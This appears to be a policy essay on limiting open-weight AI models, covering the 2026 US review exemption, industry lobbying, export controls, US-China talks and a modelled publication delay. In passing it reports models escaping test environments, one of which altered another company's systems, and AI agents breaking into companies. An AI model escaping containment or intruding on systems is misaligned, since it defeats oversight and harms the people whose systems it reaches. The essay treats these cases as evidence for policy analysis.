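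On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the exemption applies "at least for now". *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the review to open weights. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so outsiders cannot check its wording.

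### The American position in 2024 and what has changed

In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions later. A ban would also have made the risks harder to study. The agency recommended that officials collect evidence, set a threshold for each risk in advance, and be ready to act when a model crossed one. Possible responses included licensing models before release, allowing access only through a developer's servers, and barring websites from hosting restricted weights.

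The report's most useful idea is to treat the time open-weight models lag behind closed ones as a "policymaking runway". During that time, a government can study the closed model and decide whether to let open developers release models with the same ability.

GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities put it at OpenAI's Critical level in September 2026. If open models lag by six or seven months, they would match those abilities in March or April 2027, or later if so large a jump takes open developers longer.

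Much of the evidence that officials lacked in 2024 now exists. AI agents have broken into real companies, and government testers at CAISI regularly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This strengthens the case for checking open models before release, but federal policy has moved away from such checks. The NTIA wanted criteria for choosing which models to test before their developers published the weights, while the 2026 review exempts open-weight models.

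China has also taken the lead in open models. In 2024 Meta was among the leading open-weight developers, so an American law could have covered many of the most capable open models. By December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A purely domestic rule would now restrict the developers with the weaker models.

### The reasons for an exemption

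American law protects publication strongly. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2001, however, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order concerned what the program did. Model weights seem further from ordinary speech than source code does, since nobody writes or reads them. A short testing period would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban, but judges might still treat it as a restraint on publication.

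Researchers also need weights for work that a developer's service does not permit, such as examining a model's internal calculations. Ivanov, for example, could not have compared the perplexity and ability of so many models without downloading their base versions. But most such work does not require the strongest model available, so it does not justify exempting every model from review.

Defenders sometimes do need a strong model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the July attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of their security restrictions, and the company used open models on its own machines. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that one of those open models was Chinese. Developers of closed models could approve defenders in advance, as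 OpenAI does for Astra's hacking abilities. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it may not want to send its logs to the developer whose agents attacked it.

The economic argument is that open models prevent a few companies from controlling prices and access. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, so hosts compete and push the price toward the cost of computing. A small company can also adapt the model without asking its developer. These are good reasons to have open models, but a 30-day review of the few strongest ones would do their users little harm. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish weights on a regular schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

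Governments outside the United States have another reason to want models they can run themselves. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June export controls on Anthropic led to a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't check every user's nationality. Any foreign ministry or hospital that depended on its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models would have lost access because of a decision in Washington. A shutdown like this can't cut off a model that an institution runs on its own servers.

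Just Security adds that most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model, and would turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its own open-weight developers. This is a serious objection to an American ban on open release, but a weaker one to testing, which would only delay publication of models that pass. A government could also buy a private copy of a closed model's weights, though the developer would have to trust the government to protect them.

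Enforcement is the most common practical objection to restricting open release. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans because others would download the weights abroad. MacCarthy answers that people usually get models from hosting websites or cloud companies, which American law can reach. He is probably right about ordinary users. But a foreign intelligence service or a competent criminal group needs only one copy and would find it.

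Both discuss weights that a developer has already published. Before publication, an American open-weight developer is as easy to inspect as a closed one, because it too has offices, employees and a data centre. The difficulty of recalling weights is therefore a reason to review them earlier rather than exempt them. It does excuse officials from attempting the kind of control that Just Security criticises, which would make developers check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. Such checks would end open access and do little about misuse at home.

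Some people also consider tests pointless because users can strip out a published model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards too, by fine-tuning it. The comparison is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice such a customer and cut off access. A better answer is to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

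None of this constrains a developer in Beijing, and American officials often cite that as a reason not to restrict companies at home. An article in Lawfare rejects this view, calling it one of two mistaken assumptions behind American AI policy. The other is that the United States can keep most of the economic gains by denying its best models to rivals. A domestic review would still prevent American companies from adding to the danger, even if it could not stop an ability from spreading.

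### How companies profit from open release

Axios observed that a company's source of income is a fairly good guide to its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on training and recover the money by selling access to closed models. A free model of similar quality forces them to cut prices or lose customers.

Nvidia gains from any popular model that needs its chips, whoever owns the model. Shepard (2026) links open weights to chip sales in this way in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Nvidia also publishes its own models, including the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It has formed a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity and other companies to build open frontier models (members listed in GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*).

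A company behind the leaders can publish its weights to win users who would otherwise choose a better model. Chinese developers offer low prices and the freedom to modify the model. They may also lack the hardware to serve everyone. Moonshot has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, a substantial part of the capacity behind its Kimi models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Publishing the weights lets American cloud companies run Kimi on their own chips. Moonshot gives up much of the income from those companies' users, but it gains a reputation and an audience that might pay for its other services.

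Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a free model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Even so, after publishing the weights of its Llama models, Meta kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, then announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The French company Mistral sells to banks and other regulated businesses, which want to keep control of their systems. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told CNN that such customers can build cybersecurity defences suited to their own needs.

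These incentives could change under a staged restriction. If the leaders stopped at a limit and a follower caught up, the follower could charge as much as they do and would have less reason to give its weights away. Nvidia would still have its incentive, because it earns its money from chips.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he believes they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, open release slightly slows the leading companies even while it undermines formal limits. So far, the effect seems very small. Kimi K3 alarmed investors in July, but Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market four months later.

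### The campaign of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July led officials in Washington to consider restricting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reports. Two groups of companies responded within days. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups in the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to the administration that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and give the AI giants a monopoly, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

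Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter from 25 companies. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August. OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic did not. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They still want lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and treat distillation as a legitimate technique unless it breaks the law. On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which seeks regulatory support for open models as defensive tools.

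Officials announced the exemption eight days later. The timing suggests that the campaign helped, and MacCarthy partly credits it. The administration also had its own reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play. He opposed regulation in general and predicted that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

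The letter's case against banning open models is much stronger than its case against testing them. MacCarthy agrees that open models shouldn't be banned but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". He points out that Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a safety test and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost a month after customers had gained access to the model. He argues that it would make little sense to test that model carefully but exempt version 1.2 because Meta plans to publish the weights. Cybersecurity researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

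The Straits Times describes the exemption as a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such reviews because its open competitors would then face the same costs and delays. Anthropic's interest and Nvidia's chip sales don't make the proposal or the letter wrong, but neither company is a neutral source on how dangerous open weights are.

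### Trump, Congress and the incumbents

Trump does not want to slow down closed developers either. On the day he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Associated Press reported his promise never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026). Altman had taken a different position earlier that month, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

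The accord of 29 September commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge in February shows how easily a company can revise a voluntary promise. The accord includes some open-weight developers, since Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, but the reported commitments cover how a company supervises itself, not which models it may publish. Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

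The Democratic-controlled Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more willing to pass binding rules, but Trump could veto them, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Lawmakers would also have to choose between their colleagues' approach and that of the open-weight companies. The Sanders-Casar bill has no announced exemption for published weights, while hundreds of American businesses have signed a letter against restricting them.

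The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, opposes a pause, arguing that it would protect dominant firms. The claim is plausible for a limit that applies to everyone, because a challenger could not overtake the leaders by training a better model, and the leaders would keep their customers, brands and data centres.

Under a limit that exempts open developers, the leaders would instead have to stop while their competitors caught up. Within perhaps a year, customers could get a similar model from any host at close to the cost of running it. A universal limit would have the same result if open developers could publish models right up to it, because the leaders would be selling something that others gave away. Cato's objection is therefore strongest against a rule that keeps open models well below the level allowed for closed ones. A legislature that wanted such a rule for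 safety reasons would need another way to protect competition, such as requiring closed companies to offer competitors access on fair terms.

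## Ways to make limits hold when weights can be published

A national law on open-weight developers would not bind companies abroad, and it would come too late for models that people have already downloaded. The argument from open release rests on four claims: a limit binds only some developers, the others soon catch up, some of them publish their weights, and nobody can recall those weights. Most proposed remedies try to make one of the first three claims false. None of them can recall published weights, so they have to prevent the release of dangerous weights, or at least make them less dangerous by the time they are released.

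### The same tests for open and closed models

If developers had to test every highly capable model before release, a model that failed would stay private even if its developer had planned to publish the weights. Amodei asked for this in Anthropic's July statement on open weights. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants test results to settle whether open models are more dangerous, rather than having lawmakers decide in advance.

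The same test can fairly give an open and a closed model different results. Suppose testers score how much a model would help an attacker, from 0 to 100, and the limit is 40. A model scores 15 with its safeguards working and 70 without them. A developer that keeps the weights private and monitors its customers could pass, but one that publishes the weights should fail, because users can remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system on similar grounds, in which developers may open a model further as evidence grows that they can control its risks.

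Testing needs skilled staff, and the United States spends little on them. The Associated Press puts the federal testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The developers' and experts' seats would matter because open-weight companies have good reason to distrust a test written by competitors that keep their weights closed.

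Officials would also need a way to act on a failed test. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He compares this to gun control, which he thinks improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns. But each gun has to be made and smuggled separately, while one copy of a file is enough for an attack.

Amodei would also require foreign models to undergo testing before they could enter the American market. That would put some pressure on Chinese developers, whose models many American start-ups use. But a company that gives its weights away earns little from those users, so it has less to lose than an ordinary exporter. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part.

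David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He told SiliconANGLE (2026) there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is a fair argument about abilities that are already public, since one more model adds little danger, but it doesn't apply to an ability that no open model has yet. Sacks's rule would let American companies match each dangerous foreign release, but it gives them no reason to publish something dangerous first.

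### Publishing later

Delaying publication gives defenders a head start while still letting developers release the weights eventually. Any precaution has to come before the weights are published, whereas officials can still act after a closed model is released. The June export controls, for example, took Fable 5 offline within a day, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

A hypothetical model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The first company to build it keeps it closed but gives approved defenders access immediately. The software's maintainers, working at a steady rate, need six months to write all the fixes. Once a fix is out, half of the computers that still lack it install it each month. These figures are illustrative.

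Count each flaw on each vulnerable computer as one exposure. If the maintainers need T months to write the fixes, and half of the remaining computers install a fix every h months, the share of exposures left after t months is:

1 − t/T + [h / (T × ln 2)] × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

This applies until the last fix is ready. After that, the share halves every h months. With T = 6 and h = 1, the timeline looks like this:

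| Month | What happens | Exposures left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approved defenders receive the closed model | 100% |
| 1 | A 30-day government review would end | 95% |
| 3 | Amodei's longest proposed wait would end | 71% |
| 4 | Foreign open-weight developers catch up, on a short estimate of the lag | 56% |
| 6 | Maintainers finish the last fix, and an American open-weight developer matches the model | 24% |
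| 7 | Foreign open-weight developers catch up, on a longer estimate | 12% |
| 8 | The American developer may publish, if the law requires less than 10% | 6% |

The waiting period starts when defenders get the first model with the ability, so the American open-weight developer waits only two months after finishing its own. It could sell access through its servers in the meantime. This burdens a follower much less than a fixed wait of eight months for every model. On the same schedule, if defenders began serious work with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, developers could publish a model with equal hacking abilities in May 2027. Open models may reach that level in March or April.

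Real repairs would probably take longer. A fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. Some hospital equipment and factory machinery rarely gets updates. Attackers who run a published model for longer than defenders did may also find flaws that the defenders missed. The law should therefore tie the publication date to a measurable target, such as the share of important systems that have installed the fixes. It would also need a deadline for officials to justify any further delay, or they could keep open models off the market indefinitely.

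A foreign developer could still publish in month 4, when more than half of the exposures remain. To prevent that, governments would have to slow that developer down or persuade its own government to stop it.

### Slowing the developers who follow

Amodei's other measures are meant to keep followers from catching up soon. In his November essay, he asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, protect model weights and secret training methods, and act against distillation. InfoCom reports that he wants Congress to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act.

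His argument depends on China's shortage of chips. In the July statement, he argued that Chinese companies cannot build more powerful models than American ones without American hardware, and that distillation lets them get around part of the shortage. He worries most about an authoritarian state using AI for military superiority or repression, a danger that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Slower Chinese training would also help with the problem of open release, but only indirectly.

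The United States has far more AI hardware than China. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that in October 2026 the United States had chips equal to more than 30 million H100s, while China had about one million and could rent almost another million in places such as Thailand and Malaysia. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China, and that the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind.

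Those two figures are hard to reconcile if progress depends only on chips. A developer with a sixteenth of the hardware would need about two and a half years to catch up if the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, or about a year and a half if it falls by five-sixths. Part of the explanation is probably that American companies use much of their hardware to serve customers. But Chinese developers must also be saving a great deal of compute, through distillation, published research or their own better methods. Amodei's measures would reduce only the savings from distillation.

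Ending remote access could have a fairly quick effect. If it halved the computing power available to Chinese developers, they would need about eight months to make up the loss with efficiency tripling each year, or about five months with efficiency growing sixfold each year. That delay could roughly double their current lag if computing power is what holds them back.

Controls on chipmaking machines take years to have an effect. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines (the generation before the most advanced type) a year in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk warns that if imports continue at this rate, China could nearly match or match the United States in making AI chips within a decade. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of these machines. It would help keep an American lead into the 2030s but do little for a waiting period that begins next year.

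The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering individual licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, with a 25% charge and a cap of half the number sold in the United States. The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of more powerful chips and give Congress 30 days to review other licences (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). On 16 November the department tightened the rules on chip exports and on overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

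There is a good deal to say against this strategy:

- **Substitution.** Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times, and British and American testers put that model only four months behind on several hacking tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply.
- **Retaliation.** China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, as a researcher at the Brookings Institution points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.
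- **Cost to allies.** An opinion column, Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), accepts that rented chips are a real loophole. But it argues that the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, is so broad that friendly countries might turn to Chinese AI instead.
- **Distillation is also ordinary engineering.** The July letter in favour of open weights points out that developers also use it to evaluate and validate models, which a sweeping ban would hinder.

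The success of GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese developers can build good models despite chip controls. The controls may still have an effect, since nobody knows how good the model would have been with more and better chips. Retaliation seems the more serious objection, because it would affect the whole economy and could begin long before the controls slowed anyone.

Protecting weights has fewer drawbacks, because it harms only thieves. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against a foreign state. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might end up with a larger lead over China than if they raced ahead and had their best models stolen.

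None of these measures slows an open-weight developer in the United States. Measures against distillation would also lose most of their effect if an American company published a model close to the frontier, because anyone could then train on its answers without opening an account.

### Binding every state that can train such models

An agreement among all the states able to train frontier models would weaken the objection that a limit binds only some developers. It would also hold for longer. The AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years, possibly decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone.

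Limits on training would require inspectors with powers like those in the MIRI agreement, or hardware such as chips that cannot train new models. A limit on publication would be much easier to monitor. If both countries forbade their companies to publish models above a certain score in hacking or biology, each could download and test the models the other's companies released, without admitting foreign officials to its own data centres. Evidence of a violation would come only after the model was public, but companies with a name, an office and customers would know that their own government would hear about it. The agreement would not stop a thief from posting weights anonymously, or either government from using a dangerous model in secret.

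After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

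A reporting channel is useful but doesn't restrict AI development. The consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

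When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump reportedly said that both leaders want regulations, but he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so it is not yet clear what he would sign.

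China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement proposes a cap on capability or makes a promise about open weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Blaze Media mentions reports that Beijing is preparing to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. If it does so by stopping their publication, it will slow the spread of weights more than any American law could.

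The United States and China have some grounds for a narrow deal. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy points out that the two countries already work together against online scam centres and child-abuse networks. A shared limit on publishing models with dangerous biological skills would be closer to that cooperation than a general cap on AI, which both governments would see as a limit on their national power. But American export controls could make even a narrow deal harder to reach, because Washington would be asking China to restrain its companies while trying to keep those companies permanently behind.

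**The British proposal.** 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* confirms that the prime minister wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
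- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The four guardrails do not limit training or capability, and they do not mention open weights. But the fourth is hard to reconcile with publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download, so negotiators will eventually have to address open weights.

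The G20, which includes both the United States and China, has discussed AI without open rivalry. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, found no language about an AI race or competition in 71 of its official documents. That may be partly because the documents require little of anyone. The G20's 2019 AI principles, for example, are non-binding. Many poorer countries also want open models. *An AI compact* (2025), an editorial in India's Business Standard, argues that developing countries need access to them and notes that more than 100 countries take part in none of the major efforts to govern AI.

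An agreement could also make its own collapse more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power would build up while the agreement lasted, and that companies could use all of it to develop new models if the agreement broke down. Its plan for a global agreement therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing hardware, which few governments would accept today.

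### What a delay is worth

If all these measures only delay the spread of an ability, the software example gives a way to measure what the delay was worth. If everyone received the model in month 0, attackers would get the equivalent of about 4.4 months with every flaw open on every computer over the following year. They would get the equivalent of 1.1 such months if the first open model appeared in month 4, and about five days if it appeared in month 7.

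So a four-month delay would avoid about three-quarters of the exposure, and a seven-month delay about 96%, even though everyone eventually gets the same model. The limit would be worthwhile even if the critics' premises were all true. But the delay helps only if defenders start work before the open model appears.

The value of a head start also depends on how long a defence takes to build. Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. If it took five years, a six-month delay would cover a tenth of that time. In biology, keeping the ability out of published models matters far more than a short head start, which is a strong argument for data filtering and strict tests.

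Nobody can calculate how much extra time would help research on controlling AI, as one can for software repairs, because nobody knows how much work is left. The Straits Times quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The AI Futures Project believes that a year gained by slowing American companies would reduce the risk substantially if the companies used it well. A staged restriction should at least specify what researchers are to achieve before the limit rises, so that people can tell if a year has been unproductive.

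Some of the defensive work is already urgent. The prime minister said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A model that finds software flaws or designs drugs does good as well as harm, so delaying it also delays the benefits. Giving approved defenders and scientists early access would recover part of those benefits.

### What open release is good for

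Open release has benefits, and a limit that covered it would have to preserve as many of them as possible. According to the July letter that Microsoft published, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them. The letter also says that open models let companies control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. Outside researchers can learn less, though, if the developer keeps the training data secret.

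The economic benefits of open-weight models are probably large but hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but treat it only as a hint of what open-weight models might do. Amodei, whose company competes with these models, calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Hugging Face after the July attack is still the best example of a defender that needed a model it could run itself. Fortune (2026) identifies the closed models that refused much of its work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. By running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, the company analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, and kept its passwords and the attackers' data on its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready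 on their own machines before an attack. The company adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and weaker than the models that carried out the attack, but it was still good enough to investigate them. A limit set above its level would still have let Hugging Face use it for defence. The July letter supports the same point about business use. It advises companies to reserve the strongest models for the hardest problems and run cheaper, specialised ones everywhere else, so most of the economic benefit its signatories describe comes from models well below the frontier.

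A limit would preserve less of the other benefits. Safety researchers sometimes need to study the most capable models, because a dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker ones. They could study a closed model's weights inside the company, but the company would choose whom to admit unless the law gave researchers a right of access. Defenders may also need a stronger model to find flaws before an attacker does, and they would then depend on advance approval.

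Concentration of power is the hardest case, because a limit that applied only to publishing weights would let closed companies pull further ahead each year. The threshold for publication would have to rise whenever defences improved, and officials would need to publish the test results used to set it. Otherwise the safety rule could permanently protect companies that sell access to their models from competition.

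### Which remedy fits which restriction

For each kind of restriction, the table lists the claims that each remedy would weaken. "Coverage" is the claim that a limit binds only some developers, "catch-up" is the claim that others soon reach the same level, and "publication" is the claim that some of them publish their weights. The last column is about the value of the delay when all the claims are true.

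| Restriction | Equal tests before release | Later publication | Slower followers | Agreement among all capable states | Use of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Publication: tests catch dangerous models trained below the cap | Publication, for a time | Catch-up: outsiders have fewer chips for large runs | Coverage, if inspectors can find the chips | Time to prepare until smaller runs reach the same ability |
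| Limit on text prediction | Publication, if testers score the base model before release | Weak: the score does not show which defences to prepare | Catch-up, mainly through chip controls | Coverage, with a secret test that all states trust | Time for research on monitoring |
| Waiting period or safety condition | Publication, if a failed test blocks release | Publication: rivals cannot build on the model during the wait | Catch-up: preserves the lead that a wait uses up | Coverage, if inspectors can see how companies use models internally | Time to study the new model and improve safeguards |
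| Capability ban | Publication: the test also enforces the ban | Suits only a temporary ban | Catch-up, but weak for narrow skills that need little compute | Coverage, with an agreed definition | Time to build defences in case the ban fails |
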